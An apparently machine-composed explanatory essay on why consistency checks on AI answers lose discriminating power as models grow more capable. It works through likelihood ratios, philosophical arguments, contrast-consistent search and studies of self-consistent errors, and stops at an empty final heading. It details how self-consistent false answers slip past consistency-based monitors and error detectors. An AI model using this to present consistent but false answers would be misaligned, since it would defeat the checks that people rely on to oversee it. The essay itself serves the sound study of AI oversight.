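# Why consistency tests lose discriminating power as AI sources grow more capable

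## What a consistency test measures, and what it means for the test to lose power

A consistency test checks how well a set of answers fit together, without comparing any of them with the facts. Courts have long used it on witnesses. Researchers now use it on AI systems, mainly large language models, because people have begun asking these systems questions that nobody involved can settle independently, such as the value of a chess position or the odds of an event in 2035.

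An engineer asks an AI system whether a solvent will seep through a clay liner within forty years, and it answers no. She doesn't know enough chemistry to follow its reasoning and can't wait forty years, so she can only ask more questions and see whether the answers agree. The system she is judging is the *source*. She is the *checker*, the person or program that has to judge the source but cannot verify most of its answers directly. Each further question, or linked set of questions, is a *probe*, and the source passes the test if its answers agree across all the probes. How much should a pass raise her confidence, and should it raise it less when the source is a very capable reasoner?

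### Four ways of asking again

The simplest probe is to repeat the original question word for word, which is called *resampling*. Language models choose their words partly at random, so a model with no settled answer tends to give several. Ding (2026), in *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?*, analysed runs in which models answered each exam question fifty times, and scored each set of fifty by the share of answers that matched the most common one. If 45 of the 50 answers are option B, the score is 0.9.

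A *paraphrase* test changes a question's wording but keeps its meaning. In *Evaluating Superhuman Models with Consistency Checks*, Fluri, Paleka and Tramèr (2023) give the example of asking whether the Cavendish banana's share of global exports will fall below 50% by 2035, then rewording the question. The model should give the same probability both times.

*Cross-question* tests use something the checker knows about the subject. For example, nobody knows what the men's 100-metre record will be in 2028 or 2036, but the 2036 record cannot be slower than the 2028 one, because a record only improves.

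*Logical* tests require only the rules of logic and probability, not knowledge of the subject. *Dutch Books for Language Models* (Andrews and Sarkar, 2026) reports a case in which a model put the chance of a small fall in a stock at 0.4000, the chance of a small rise at 0.3833, and the chance of one or the other at 0.8167. The first two add up to 0.7833, so the three numbers cannot all be right. The paper measures such gaps by treating the stated probabilities as betting prices. By a theorem of the statistician Bruno de Finetti, a set of probabilities is coherent exactly when no combination of bets at those prices guarantees a profit (a "Dutch book"). The measure is the largest guaranteed profit per unit staked, which equals the smallest margin such that changing each probability by no more than that margin can make the set coherent. In the stock example, the gap of 0.0334 is spread over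 three numbers, so the measure is about 0.011.

The answer should stay the same in resampling and paraphrase tests, but answers should differ in a particular way in cross-question and logical tests. Pres, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, call these requirements invariance and equivariance, and note that a checker can often apply both without an outside record of the truth.

A source can do well on one kind of consistency test and badly on another. In Andrews and Sarkar's experiment, the open-weight model GPT-OSS-120B scored nearly perfectly on resampling, giving the same answer on all five repetitions of a question 95% of the time. Yet on 48 of the 100 stock-days they examined, its probabilities allowed a guaranteed profit of at least 0.1% of the stake. Fluri and colleagues found a similar gap in an older model, GPT-3.5-turbo, whose answers differed by more than 20 percentage points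 in about 6% of tests when the question was repeated word for word and in about 30% when it was paraphrased.

A consistency test is also easier to pass when the source sees all the questions at once, since it can fit its answers to one another as it writes them. Andrews and Sarkar put each of fourteen related questions to GPT-OSS-120B in a separate session, so that the model could not see its other answers. When they put all fourteen into a single query, the incoherence almost disappeared.

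### What follows from a failure, and from a pass

Fluri and colleagues supplied the general framework. A consistency rule has the form

P(x₁, x₂, …) ⇒ Q(y₁, y₂, …)

where P is a relation among questions that a human can verify, and Q is a relation that must then hold among the *true* answers, whatever they are. The checker does not need to know the true answers. If the source's answers violate Q, at least one of them is wrong, although nothing in the violation picks out which.

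Their chess experiments show how much a consistency test can achieve. Leela Chess Zero is a program that plays far above human level, so no human can reliably grade its individual judgments. But its estimate of a position already assumes best play, so the estimate should barely change when someone plays the move Leela recommends. In one position from a master-level game, Leela estimated Black's chance of winning at 68% and recommended a rook move. After that move, its estimate for Black fell to 0%. The move was a blunder that gave White a chance to force checkmate, and a beginner could have seen that something was wrong by comparing the two percentages.

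A pass does not support a comparable deduction. Q must hold among the source's answers if they are all true, but it can also hold when some are false. Fluri and colleagues make this point when discussing false negatives, and they warn against placing absolute trust in future models that pass simple checks. In *When Stability Fails* (2026), three language models had to select genes from experimental data according to a statistical threshold. Each model's lists were nearly identical across repeated runs, yet some of these stable lists shared no genes with the list from a standard statistical analysis.

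A failed test is strong evidence of an error only if the rule behind the test is sound. Fluri and colleagues include a question about a US–China conflict causing at least 100 deaths, and one of its supposed paraphrases asks about 100 "casualties", a word that often includes the wounded. A source could answer both correctly and give different numbers. They checked their paraphrases by hand but acknowledge that a few unsound ones may remain. So true answers will sometimes fail a test, either because the probe was faulty or because the source answered a related question incorrectly.

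In strict logic, then, failing the test is a fallible proof that the source made an error, and passing it proves nothing. A pass can still be evidence, but we need probability to say how much.

### A weak source and a strong one

The *likelihood ratio* of a test result is the probability of that result if the answer is true, divided by its probability if the answer is false. Bayes' rule has a convenient form when one works in odds, where a probability p corresponds to odds of p / (1 − p):

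odds after the result = odds before the result × likelihood ratio

A likelihood ratio of 1 leaves the checker's odds unchanged. Suppose a hypothetical weak source answers 60% of questions correctly, and 90% of its true answers and 30% of its false answers pass a certain consistency test. A pass then has a likelihood ratio of 0.90 / 0.30 = 3, which raises the odds that the answer is true from 1.5 to 4.5 and the probability from 0.60 to 0.82.

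Suppose we give the same test to a strong source that is right 95% of the time. Its true answers pass 99% of the time, but its false answers are also well constructed, and 90% of them pass. The likelihood ratio for a pass is 0.99 / 0.90 = 1.1. A pass therefore raises the odds that an answer is true from 19 to 20.9, and the probability from 0.95 to 0.954.

| | Weak source | Strong source |
|---|---|---|
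| Probability of truth before the test | 0.60 | 0.95 |
| True answers that pass | 90% | 99% |
| False answers that pass | 30% | 90% |
| Likelihood ratio of a pass | 3 | 1.1 |
| Probability of truth after a pass | 0.82 | 0.954 |
| Likelihood ratio of a failure | 0.14 | 0.10 |
| Probability of truth after a failure | 0.18 | 0.66 |
| False answers that the test catches | 70% | 10% |

The checker is right to trust the strong source more, both before and after the test, but almost none of that trust comes from the test. Of 1,000 answers from the weak source, 400 are false and the test catches 280 of them, so keeping only the answers that pass cuts the error rate from 40% to 18%. Of 1,000 answers from the strong source, 50 are false and the test catches 5, so keeping only the answers that pass cuts the error rate from 5% to about 4.6%.

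Failing the test is still evidence that an answer is false. The ratio for a failure is 0.14 for the weak source and 0.10 for the strong one, so a single failure is slightly stronger evidence when it comes from the strong source. But the strong source's false answers, which the checker needs the test to catch, rarely fail. The bottom half of the table also shows that a failed answer from the strong source is still more likely true than false, at 0.66, because the source was so reliable to begin with. This fits Fluri and colleagues' point that a violation shows some answer in the set is wrong, but not necessarily the one the checker cares about.

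Researchers usually summarise an error detector by its *AUROC*, the probability that it ranks a randomly chosen error as more suspect than a randomly chosen correct answer, with ties counting half. *Too Consistent to Detect* (Tan, Sun and colleagues, 2025) uses it this way and treats 0.5 as random guessing. For a pass-or-fail test, the AUROC is one half plus half the difference between the two pass rates, which is 0.80 for the weak source and 0.545 for the strong one. The AUROC does not depend on how often the source is right, so it describes the test separately from the source's general reliability.

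If a claim passes two probes, the checker may multiply the ratios only if the results have *conditional independence*, meaning that, given that the claim is true, or given that it is false, one result carries no information about the other. With the weak source, two such passes would give a ratio of 9 and a probability of 0.93. But if every answer that passes the first probe is certain to pass the second, the second pass has a ratio of 1 and the probability stays at 0.82. Probes of the same source may well be closer to this second case, because a single mistaken belief can produce all the replies.

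The rates Ding reports can be used to calculate real likelihood ratios. The data come from 53 participants in a graduate computing course, who ran OpenAI's GPT-4.1 models, released in 2025 and now well behind the frontier, on difficult four-option science questions. If a source passes when at least 80% of its fifty replies agree, a pass has a likelihood ratio of roughly 1.6 for the smaller GPT-4.1-mini and 1.2 for the full GPT-4.1 on the same questions. The gap is only approximate, since other batches of runs put the smaller model's ratio as low as 1.3. But 48% of the full model's high-agreement answers were wrong, which Ding explains by saying that when agreement clusters near its maximum, it can no longer separate right answers from wrong ones. The full model was also no more accurate than the smaller one (48% against 52%), unlike the strong source in the invented example, whose accuracy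 rose as the test lost power.

### The argument in numbered premises

The *discriminating power* of a test is the difference between how often true answers pass it and how often false answers do. A test has no discriminating power when both pass equally often. A *false account* is a set of answers that describes the world wrongly, whether or not the source believes it.

1. There are false accounts whose answers are fully consistent with one another.
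2. As a source becomes more capable, its false accounts come to pass a given consistency test nearly as often as its true ones.
3. The discriminating power of the test depends only on the difference between how true and false answers fare on it.
4. Therefore, as a source becomes more capable, the test loses discriminating power.

The argument appears valid, and premise 3 only states a definition. Premise 1 is easy to establish. Andrews and Sarkar observe that a forecaster who is certain that every stock will rise by exactly 150% is perfectly coherent. Paleka, Sudhir and colleagues (2024) note in *Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters* that someone who answers 50% to every question passes their paraphrase and negation checks.

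Premise 1, however, gives very little support to premise 2. The existence of a consistent false account does not mean that a capable source's errors will form one. The forecaster who always answers 50% fails as soon as the checker asks about conditional probabilities, because the chance of A times the chance of B given A should equal the chance of both, and 50% times 50% is 25%. Paleka and colleagues expect that passing a wide variety of checks is hard without a consistent model of the world. That is a fair point against simple tricks, but it is less clear that it counts against a source whose model of the world is consistent but wrong in some places.

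The argument therefore depends mainly on premise 2, which is an empirical claim. The idea is that a source can use its skill in drawing inferences from a false starting point as well as a true one, and that growing skill removes *slips* (answers that contradict the rest of the source's account) but leaves self-consistent errors (wrong answers that the source repeats with the same meaning every time). Falling failure rates are not enough to confirm this. Fluri and colleagues observed such a fall in Leela. When they let it search eight times as many positions before answering, the share of cases in which its estimate shifted noticeably after its own recommended move fell from 19.5% to 6.5%.

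But a falling failure rate is ambiguous. The strong source in the table fails about 14.5 times in 1,000, and the test has nearly stopped working on it. Suppose a far better source is wrong on fewer than 7 questions in 1,000, and its false answers still fail 70% of the time and its true answers 1% of the time. It also fails about 14.5 times in 1,000, even though the test still catches its few errors as well as ever. A checker who sees only passes and failures cannot tell which source she has. To tell them apart, she needs some anchors, which are probes whose true answers she can establish without the source.

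Studies that did have the true answers differ on whether consistency indicates accuracy. *When Agents Disagree With Themselves* (2026) compared repeated runs of AI agents. On easy tasks, Gemini's success rate was 16.5 percentage points higher when its behaviour was consistent, and GPT-5's was 6.8 points higher. Claude's was 0.5 points lower, and it stayed above 90% whether or not the runs agreed. *Decomposed Prompting Does Not Fix Knowledge Gaps* (2026) reports that agreement between a model's answers to a question asked whole and asked in steps is still a strong indicator of accuracy.

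Premise 2 refers to "a given consistency test" because a source can become capable enough to pass one test and still fail a harder one. In the experiments of Fluri and colleagues, severe violations of the rule that the probabilities of an event and its negation must sum to one fell from 52.6% with GPT-3.5-turbo to 10.9% with GPT-4, while severe violations of Bayes' rule fell only from 68.6% to 58.8%. *LLM-as-a-Prophet* (2025) found most of the models it covered excellent on two forms of logical consistency. A year later Andrews and Sarkar, using a more exhaustive test and separate sessions, found measurable incoherence in all fifteen models they tried, including Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol. Present systems have evidently not reached the point where every false account passes every test. The argument doesn't require that they have, because it is about the trend as sources grow more capable.

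### Whether coherence rises without truth

The invented strong source is far more coherent and far more accurate than the weak one, yet the test still lost its power. The four numbered lines therefore don't rely on the stronger claim people sometimes read into the argument, that coherence rises *independently* of truth, so that more capable systems become smoother without becoming more accurate. The argument also doesn't imply that consistency never mattered, since a pass from the weak source justified raising confidence from 0.60 to 0.82.

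The bolder thesis looks doubtful as a generalisation. Andrews and Sarkar's fifteen models rank in nearly the same order by coherence as by accuracy, with a rank correlation of 0.91. Paleka and colleagues, working with earlier models, found correlations between 0.49 and 0.85 when they pooled all their checks, though on one set of questions the negation check alone correlated with accuracy in the wrong direction. Ding's comparison of GPT-4.1 with its smaller variant does show agreement rising without accuracy, but it covers only one pair of models.

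These correlations compare sources with one another, however, so they don't answer the original argument. A checker choosing between two systems may reasonably prefer the more coherent one, and in the table she would choose correctly. But the engineer with the clay liner has already chosen her source and wants to know whether this answer is true. A correlation across fifteen models can be nearly perfect even if the test has an AUROC barely above 0.5 when applied to the best model's answers.

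Repairing answers after the fact can also make them consistent without making them more accurate. *Logically Consistent Accurate Forecasts* (Yuan, Alur and colleagues, 2026) compares ways to repair the forecasts of a GPT-5.1 forecaster with access to web search, whose probabilities for related events often broke the rules of probability. Two of the repairs removed every violation it measured. One moved the forecasts mathematically onto a consistent set, and the average squared error fell by 2.8%. The other used a language model with no special training for the task, and the error rose by 4.0%. Both sets of forecasts would pass any test built from the same rules, so such a test alone could not identify the more accurate set.

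## Why a false account can be fully consistent

Premise 1 covers detailed and plausible false accounts as well as the easy, silly examples, such as the forecaster who is certain that every stock will rise by 150%. This wider scope makes the premise more important. Philosophers had worked out most of the reasons it extends to plausible accounts by the middle of the twentieth century, while arguing about what truth is.

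### A fairy tale without contradictions

According to a *coherence theory of truth*, a statement is true if it agrees with the other statements in a system. The older *correspondence theory* requires agreement with the facts. In the early 1930s, some members of the Vienna Circle, a group of philosophers and scientists, moved towards the coherence view. They had hoped to base all of science on plain records of observation, such as a record that a certain person saw a pointer at 10.5. But an observer can make a mistake or lie, and a printer can garble the record. Otto Neurath and others therefore treated observation records as open to revision, like everything else in science. If every statement is open to revision, it seems that a statement can only be compared with other statements.

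Moritz Schlick (1934), in *The Foundation of Knowledge*, argued that a coherence theorist would have to count a fairy story as no less true than a chemistry textbook if the story contained no contradictions. Schlick could invent a grotesque world and place it on a distant star, where no observation could conflict with it. He added that he didn't need the star, because if agreement is all that counts, the storyteller can equally demand that everyone else change their descriptions to fit his.

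Schlick's second argument is closer to the checker's problem. If some statements in a set contradict one another, one person can restore consistency by dropping some of them, and another by dropping others. The two resulting systems are each consistent but incompatible with each other, so at least one contains a falsehood. Schlick concluded that coherence alone allows "any number of consistent systems of statements" and so cannot single out the true one.

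Schlick argued that the coherence view had seemed plausible because its defenders had considered only statements that actually occur in science. Those statements derive from observation, which is why a lack of contradiction among them is a fair sign of truth. Similarly, agreement among witnesses in court impresses us largely because we think they saw the same event. The engineer who asked about the clay liner is in a weaker position. Agreement among the source's answers should impress her only so far as she has reason to think that facts about the solvent and the clay shaped those answers.

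A coherence theorist might try to exclude the fairy tale by adding a rule of economy that keeps whichever system requires the fewest changes to what people already assert. Schlick replied that we would first have to decide whose assertions to include. We would want to leave out jokes and deliberate lies, and we can't identify those without asking where each assertion came from.

Schlick was attacking a definition, however, whereas a checker only treats consistency as evidence. One fairy tale is enough to refute the definition, but consistency can still be useful evidence despite such counterexamples, just as a medical test can be useful even though some healthy people test positive.

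### Keeping one false answer

Schlick's storyteller invents a whole world, whereas an AI system is more likely to be right about most things and wrong about a few. It isn't obvious that a single falsehood can be consistent with so many truths, since one would expect it to contradict one of them eventually.

The American philosopher W. V. Quine argued in *Two Dogmas of Empiricism* (1951) that observations test our beliefs together, not one at a time. When an observation conflicts with our beliefs, logic requires us to change at least one of them but doesn't determine which. We can therefore keep any statement "come what may" if we are willing to change enough of the others.

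One of Quine's examples is the belief that there are brick houses on Elm Street. A visitor who walks down the street and sees only timber would ordinarily give the belief up. But she could keep it by deciding that she was on the wrong street or, as Quine suggested for extreme cases, that she was hallucinating. Quine thought that people usually revise the belief closest to the observation because they prefer to disturb the rest as little as possible, which is sensible but not required by logic.

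Suppose the engineer tells her source that traces of the solvent have turned up in a monitoring well outside the liner. The source can keep its answer without contradiction by attributing the traces to an older spill. But it is now committed to a spill that happened at some time and place, and she can ask about both. Each adjustment made to defend a falsehood adds claims that must also fit with the rest of the account. A source that is poor at drawing inferences may well contradict itself after three or four adjustments.

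Quine allowed people to revise the laws of logic, but a checker holds those laws fixed and counts any breach as a failure, so a source cannot save an answer that contradicts itself. Quine also insisted that the edge of the system must be "kept squared with experience", so he was not saying that all consistent systems are equally good. Even with these two limits, any false answer that does not contradict itself belongs to at least one fully consistent account, which is enough for premise 1.

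### A world made with a false past

The older spill looks like an excuse, but some false accounts need no excuses, so a checker can't rely on excuses to recognise them. In 1857 the English naturalist Philip Henry Gosse published *Omphalos*, which tried to reconcile geology with the book of Genesis. The title is Greek for "navel" and alludes to the old question of whether Adam had one.

Gosse began by observing that living things go round in a cycle. A hen comes from an egg, and the egg from a hen. If God created the first members of each species, he must have started the cycle at some stage, and whichever stage he chose, the new organism would carry signs of earlier stages that never happened. Gosse called such signs *prochronic*, meaning outside time. The Spectator's review of the book in January 1858 gave the example of a physiologist who examines Adam within an hour of his creation and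 judges him to be between twenty-five and thirty years old.

Much of Gosse's book is an imaginary tour of newly created plants and animals in the company of experts. A botanist cuts samples from a huge locust tree and counts 72 rings to the foot. At that rate the trunk's 25-foot radius would contain 1,800 rings, but he lowers his estimate to 1,500 years because a tree's inner rings tend to be wider. Under Gosse's hypothesis the tree is a few minutes old, yet the botanist has made no error of method. Gosse adds that other parts of the tree would confirm what the rings indicate. He argues similarly that a creator could have made starlight already on its way to us, so seeing a distant star wouldn't prove that the star is old.

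In one account the world is old, and in the other it is young but contains a complete record of a past it never had. The two accounts agree about every ring, fossil and layer of rock. The palaeontologist Stephen Jay Gould, quoted in the Aquila Report's review of *Omphalos*, called Gosse's idea "utterly untestable" because the world would look the same in every detail either way. Each observation therefore has a likelihood ratio of 1 between the two accounts. No fossil could count against Gosse's version, but nearly everyone still rejects it because they found it implausible to begin with.

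The two accounts contradict each other about the past, so at least one is false. Each is consistent on its own, so we don't need to know which is false to see that premise 1 is true.

A defender of consistency tests could fairly object that the argument in *Omphalos* applies to digging and drilling as much as to questioning, so it looks like a puzzle about all knowledge of the past rather than a problem for these tests in particular. The engineer's case is different, because in forty years somebody will be able to check whether the solvent has come through. Premise 1 would be more useful to her if it also held for ordinary false accounts that an observation could expose, and a simple counting argument shows that it does.

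### Counting the consistent worlds

Suppose only two facts are in question: whether the solvent shrinks the clay and whether the liner already has cracks. There are four combinations, each a complete *world* as far as these facts go. A yes/no question about these facts is defined by the worlds in which its answer is yes. For example, the answer to "Is at least one of them true?" is yes in three of the four. Since the answer can be yes or no in each world, there are 2⁴ = 16 logically distinct questions, including two trivial ones whose answer is always yes or always no.

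A source that answered all sixteen questions by tossing a coin could produce any of 2¹⁶ = 65,536 sets of answers. Only four of these are consistent, because the source's answers to the two basic questions determine which world it is describing, and the other fourteen answers must match that world. One of the four is true, and the other three are false.

With ten independent facts the same steps give much larger numbers:

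- There are 2¹⁰ = 1,024 worlds.
- There are 2¹⁰²⁴ logically distinct questions, a number with 309 digits.
- There are 2 to the power 2¹⁰²⁴ ways to answer all of them.
- Only 1,024 of those ways are consistent, one for each world.

Nobody could ask that many questions, but 1,024 are enough to illustrate the point. The checker describes each world and asks whether it is the actual one. Of the 2¹⁰²⁴ possible sets of replies, only the 1,024 with exactly one yes are consistent. A source that guessed at random would pass with a probability of less than one in 10³⁰⁵.

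A consistency test is therefore about as good as a test can be at detecting guesswork, but it cannot distinguish among the 1,024 sets of answers that remain. A source that has settled on one world and answers every question accordingly will pass whether that world is the true one or one of the 1,023 false ones. For such sources, a pass has a likelihood ratio of exactly 1.

Ten of the false worlds differ from the truth on only one fact. We can also quantify Quine's claim. If a source gets one particular fact wrong, 512 of the 1,024 worlds contain that error, and one of those 512 is correct on every other fact.

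Real facts are seldom independent, and a checker who knows how they are connected can rule out more false accounts. Suppose the engineer asks ten yes/no questions: whether the solvent will have come through by year 4, by year 8, and so on up to year 40. Once one answer is yes, all later answers must also be yes. This cuts the 1,024 possible sets of answers to eleven, one for each of the ten intervals in which the solvent might first come through and one in which it never does within the forty years. Ten of the eleven are still false, however, and a source that answers no to all ten questions passes even if the solvent will in fact come through in year 30. To narrow the list further, she needs an anchor. Measuring at year 20 would eliminate five or six of the eleven, but she would then be observing the liner rather than questioning the source.

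A source that knows a great deal about clay is far more likely to settle on the true world, or one close to it, than on a world chosen at random. So although there are 1,023 false worlds for every true one, that ratio doesn't give the odds that a consistent source is wrong. Counting establishes which accounts are possible, but the checker needs other evidence to judge how likely each one is.

### Using consistency to look for truth inside a model

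Machine-learning researchers had the same problem when they tested the consistency of a language model's inner workings rather than its answers. In *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision*, Burns, Ye and colleagues (2022) wanted a way to get correct answers from a model even when the text it produces is false. A model may, for example, repeat common misconceptions because it learned from text that people wrote. The usual remedy is to have people mark answers as right or wrong, but they can't do this for questions beyond their own knowledge.

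They looked for the truth in the model's *activations*, the numbers it computes internally while processing text. Activations encode many features of a text, such as its language or mood, and one of these might be whether a statement is true. Their central idea was that if a statement is true, its negation is false, and that few other features behave this way.

Their method, *contrast-consistent search*, starts with a list of yes/no questions such as "Are cats mammals?" For each question the researchers made one text ending in "Yes" and another ending in "No", fed both to the model and recorded the activations. They then subtracted the average activations of all the "Yes" texts from those of each "Yes" text, and did the same for the "No" texts, so that the final word would no longer distinguish the two. Finally they fitted a simple formula, called a *classifier*, that turns a text's activations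 into a number between 0 and 1, written p⁺ for the "Yes" text and p⁻ for the "No" text. If the classifier has found truth, these are the probabilities that each text is true.

Nobody told the classifier any correct answers. Its settings were simply the ones that made the following quantity as small as possible, on average, over all the questions:

(p⁺ − (1 − p⁻))² + min(p⁺, p⁻)²

The left-hand part is the *consistency term*, which is zero when the two probabilities add up to 1. The right-hand part is the *confidence term*, which is zero when either probability is zero. The method needs both terms, as a few cases show.

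| p⁺ | p⁻ | Consistency term | Confidence term | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.9 | 0.2 | 0.01 | 0.04 | 0.05 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |

A classifier evaluated only on the consistency term could get a perfect score by giving every text 0.5, just as a forecaster can pass a negation check by always answering 50%. It could also get a perfect score on the confidence term alone by calling every text false.

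Swapping p⁺ and p⁻ doesn't change the total, so a classifier that gets every question right has the same score as one that gets every question wrong. Burns and colleagues acknowledged this, and in their evaluations they used whichever of the two readings was more accurate. They also described a way to identify the false side without outside help. If the classifier puts two statements on opposite sides, one of them must be false, so the claim that both are true must also be false. The side where the classifier puts that combined claim is therefore the false side.

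Averaged over five models and ten sets of questions, the method was right 71.2% of the time. Asking the models directly, with a correction for any bias towards one answer, gave 67.2%, while a classifier fitted using the correct answers reached 83.7%. In another experiment, the researchers put a string of absurd answers before each question, including the claim that telescopes work by beams emitted from the eye. For one model, UnifiedQA, the accuracy of direct answers fell from 80.4% to 70.9%, but the method's accuracy held up, at 83.8%.

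### What the search found instead

Farquhar, Varma and colleagues at Google proved in *Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery* (2023) that any yes/no feature of the questions, however irrelevant, can achieve a perfect consistency score.

Let h be any rule that assigns 1 or 0 to each question, such as 1 if the question contains an even number of letters and 0 otherwise. A classifier can set p⁺ = h and p⁻ = 1 − h. Its consistency term is then (h − (1 − (1 − h)))² = (h − h)² = 0. Its confidence term is the square of the smaller of h and 1 − h, which is also 0 because h is either 0 or 1. The total is therefore 0 for every question, the lowest possible value.

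Ten yes/no questions and their negations can be answered in 2²⁰ ways, a little over a million. If each question and its negation must get opposite answers, 1,024 sets of answers remain, and all of them score perfectly for consistency.

A second theorem covers classifiers that are imperfect or unsure. Take any classifier and any target pattern of yeses and noes. On each question where the two disagree, replace p⁺ with 1 − p⁺ and p⁻ with 1 − p⁻, so that 0.9 and 0.2 become 0.1 and 0.8. The classifier now reproduces the target pattern and its score is the same as before. (The proof uses a slightly corrected confidence term, because the original favoured probabilities near 0 over probabilities near 1.)

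Farquhar and colleagues acknowledge that their theorems prove only that such classifiers exist. The fitting procedure may not find one, and a formula this simple may not even be able to express one using a real model's activations. The method might still work if truth happened to be the easiest consistent feature to find.

Researchers tested this on film reviews, which the method had classified well as positive or negative. They added the word "Banana" to the end of a random half of the reviews and "Shed" to the rest, then fitted the classifier fifty times from different random starting values, using the activations of Chinchilla, a language model with 70 billion parameters. Accuracy on whether the review was positive fell to 50%, which is chance. Many of the fifty classifiers predicted with 100% accuracy whether the text ended in "Banana" or "Shed". Classifying by the added word satisfied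 the consistency requirement as well as classifying by the right answer did, and the word was more prominent in the activations.

Another of their experiments is closer to the false accounts that worry a checker. The model had to identify the topic of a short text after reading examples of answers by a character called Alice. Alice was right about most topics, but she disliked capitalism and always gave the wrong answer when the text was about a company. Almost half of the classifiers predicted Alice's wrong answer on texts about companies, but did well on other topics. Such a classifier would seem very accurate to anyone who didn't check it on companies, and no test of negation would expose it.

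The effect was not universal. Two simpler methods stayed accurate on the company texts, and so did contrast-consistent search when applied to a model trained to follow instructions. Farquhar and colleagues also warn that their classifiers may not have located a character's beliefs. In a version of the film-review test where Alice states her opinion outright, a classifier could get the same result by detecting whether the word "positive" or "negative" in her opinion matches the one at the end of the text.

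Another result also suggests that consistency contributed little to the method's original success. Principal component analysis, a standard technique for finding the direction in which data vary most, makes no use of consistency. When Burns and colleagues applied it to the differences between the "Yes" and "No" activations, they got 70.1% accuracy, compared with 71.2% for their own method. Farquhar and colleagues found that the two techniques tend to give the same answers. Both probably pick up the most prominent difference between the texts. In ordinary questions, that difference is often whether the text is true, and in those cases the method works.

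Both papers used models that are now several generations old, so their percentages are weak evidence about current systems. The proof doesn't depend on the model, but it concerns only negation. Burns has suggested that few features would satisfy a longer list of constraints. Farquhar and colleagues doubt that this would solve the problem, because representing what various people believe helps a model predict human writing, and a person's mistaken beliefs can satisfy the longer list too.

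### Possible accounts and actual errors

The counting argument establishes premise 1 beyond reasonable doubt, but premise 2 needs separate evidence. The Banana and Alice experiments don't provide it, because they concern classifiers that researchers fitted to a model's activations, and a model's own answers may behave differently.

How many wrong answers a consistency test catches depends on how the errors arise. The engineer asks two invented sources, each wrong on 5% of questions, whether the solvent will seep through the liner and, in a separate session, whether the liner will hold. The first source makes its errors independently, as if it worked out each reply from scratch. When it is wrong about the seepage, it has a 95% chance of being right about the liner. The two replies then contradict each other, so the test catches 95% of its wrong answers. The second source bases both replies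 on a single belief about the clay. When that belief is wrong, both replies are wrong but consistent, so the test catches none of its wrong answers.

The same false worlds are available to both sources, but a pass has a likelihood ratio of 0.95 / 0.05 = 19 for the source with independent errors and 1 for the source with a single belief. The engineer can't determine by logic alone which of the two a real language model resembles.

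## Which mistakes remain when models improve

Real language models make both kinds of error. Some wrong answers change when the question is repeated, and others keep the same meaning every time. If premise 2 is right, the changing errors should disappear faster than the repeated ones as models improve, leaving fewer errors for a consistency test to catch.

### Errors that scatter and errors that repeat

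Tan and colleagues counted both kinds in nine models: five versions of Alibaba's Qwen2.5, with 3 to 72 billion parameters, and four of Meta's Llama 3.1 and 3.2, with 1 to 70 billion. (Parameters are the numbers that training adjusts, and their count is the usual measure of a model's size.) The science questions came from SciQ and the trivia questions from TriviaQA.

For each question, they first had a model answer by picking the most likely next word at every step. If that answer was wrong, they asked the same question fifteen more times with some randomness switched on. A program then compared the sixteen answers in pairs and treated two as equivalent if each implied the other. An error counted as self-consistent if all sixteen answers agreed, and as *scattered* if even one differed. This standard is strict, since an error that a model repeats in fourteen of the fifteen extra answers still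 counts as scattered.

Scattered errors fell markedly as the models grew. Self-consistent errors stayed about level or rose slightly.

A consistency test can become less effective even if the number of self-consistent errors stays the same. Suppose a small model gets 400 of 1,000 questions wrong, and on 100 of those it gives the same wrong answer when asked again. A larger model gets only 150 wrong, but it also repeats its wrong answer on 100. The larger model is the better source, but repeating the questions reveals only a third of its errors, compared with three quarters of the small model's.

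Part of the steady remainder could come from mistakes in the answer key. If a reference answer is wrong, every model that answers correctly will be marked as making the same error, whatever its size. Tan and colleagues reviewed 300 of their automatic grades by hand and disagreed with one, but that review didn't test the key. Faulty keys probably explain only a small part, though, because good models would share the supposed errors, and Llama 3.1 70B repeated only 9.6% of Qwen2.5 14B's errors.

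It is less clear how the remaining errors arise. When a small model gives three different wrong answers to a question, its larger version may consistently give one of them. Some of the large model's self-consistent errors would then come from questions the small model got wrong inconsistently, while the large model would have learned the right answers to other questions that the small model consistently got wrong. Tan and colleagues suggest that common misconceptions in the training text, or biases from later training, may be responsible, but they did not test either explanation.

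### What the detectors missed

Tan and colleagues then measured how well existing error detectors catch each type of error. They built two test sets with equal numbers of wrong answers, all self-consistent in one and all scattered in the other. The AUROCs below are for Llama 3.1 8B on SciQ.

| Detector | What it examines | Scattered errors | Self-consistent errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Semantic entropy | How widely ten sampled answers spread in meaning | 0.88 | 0.46 |
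| Answer probability | How likely the model found its own words | 0.82 | 0.63 |
| Self-assessment | How likely the model finds it that its answer is true | 0.76 | 0.63 |
| Classifier trained on TriviaQA | The model's activations | 0.91 | 0.73 |
| Classifier trained on SciQ | The model's activations | 0.92 | 0.79 |

The set-up guarantees a fall close to the one seen here, from 0.88 to 0.46. Semantic entropy sorts ten sampled answers into groups by meaning and measures the spread across the groups, which is zero when all ten answers mean the same thing. Tan and colleagues selected these errors because fifteen samples agreed, so ten samples drawn at the same level of randomness will show hardly any disagreement.

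The AUROC can fall below 0.5. Suppose every self-consistent error has zero spread, and so do 92% of the correct answers. Each error then ties with those correct answers and ranks as less suspect than the other 8%. A tie counts as half, so the AUROC is half of 0.92, or 0.46.

The other rows are more informative, because those detectors don't compare samples. The objection still partly applies to answer probability, since a model that always gives the same answer usually assigns it a high probability. The classifiers are the best evidence. Tan and colleagues trained them on the model's activations, using answers already marked right or wrong, so they could in principle have detected some internal sign of error that never reaches the text. The classifiers' scores still fell by between 0.13 and 0.18. At 0.79, though, the better one remains far above chance, so the model's activations contain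 some trace of these errors that a checker who sees only the answers can't use.

The entropy figures also allow a rough estimate of how a resampling test's performance changes as models grow. An AUROC is an average over errors, so the AUROC for a mixture is the average of 0.88 for scattered errors and 0.46 for self-consistent ones, weighted by their shares. It would be about 0.78 for the invented small model above, where a quarter of the errors are self-consistent, and about 0.60 for the larger one, where two thirds are. These estimates make the simplifying assumption that the two AUROCs don't change with model size. Across the four models that Tan and colleagues tested, they ranged from 0.82 to 0.92 for scattered errors and from 0.36 to 0.54 for self-consistent ones.

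### Asking in other words

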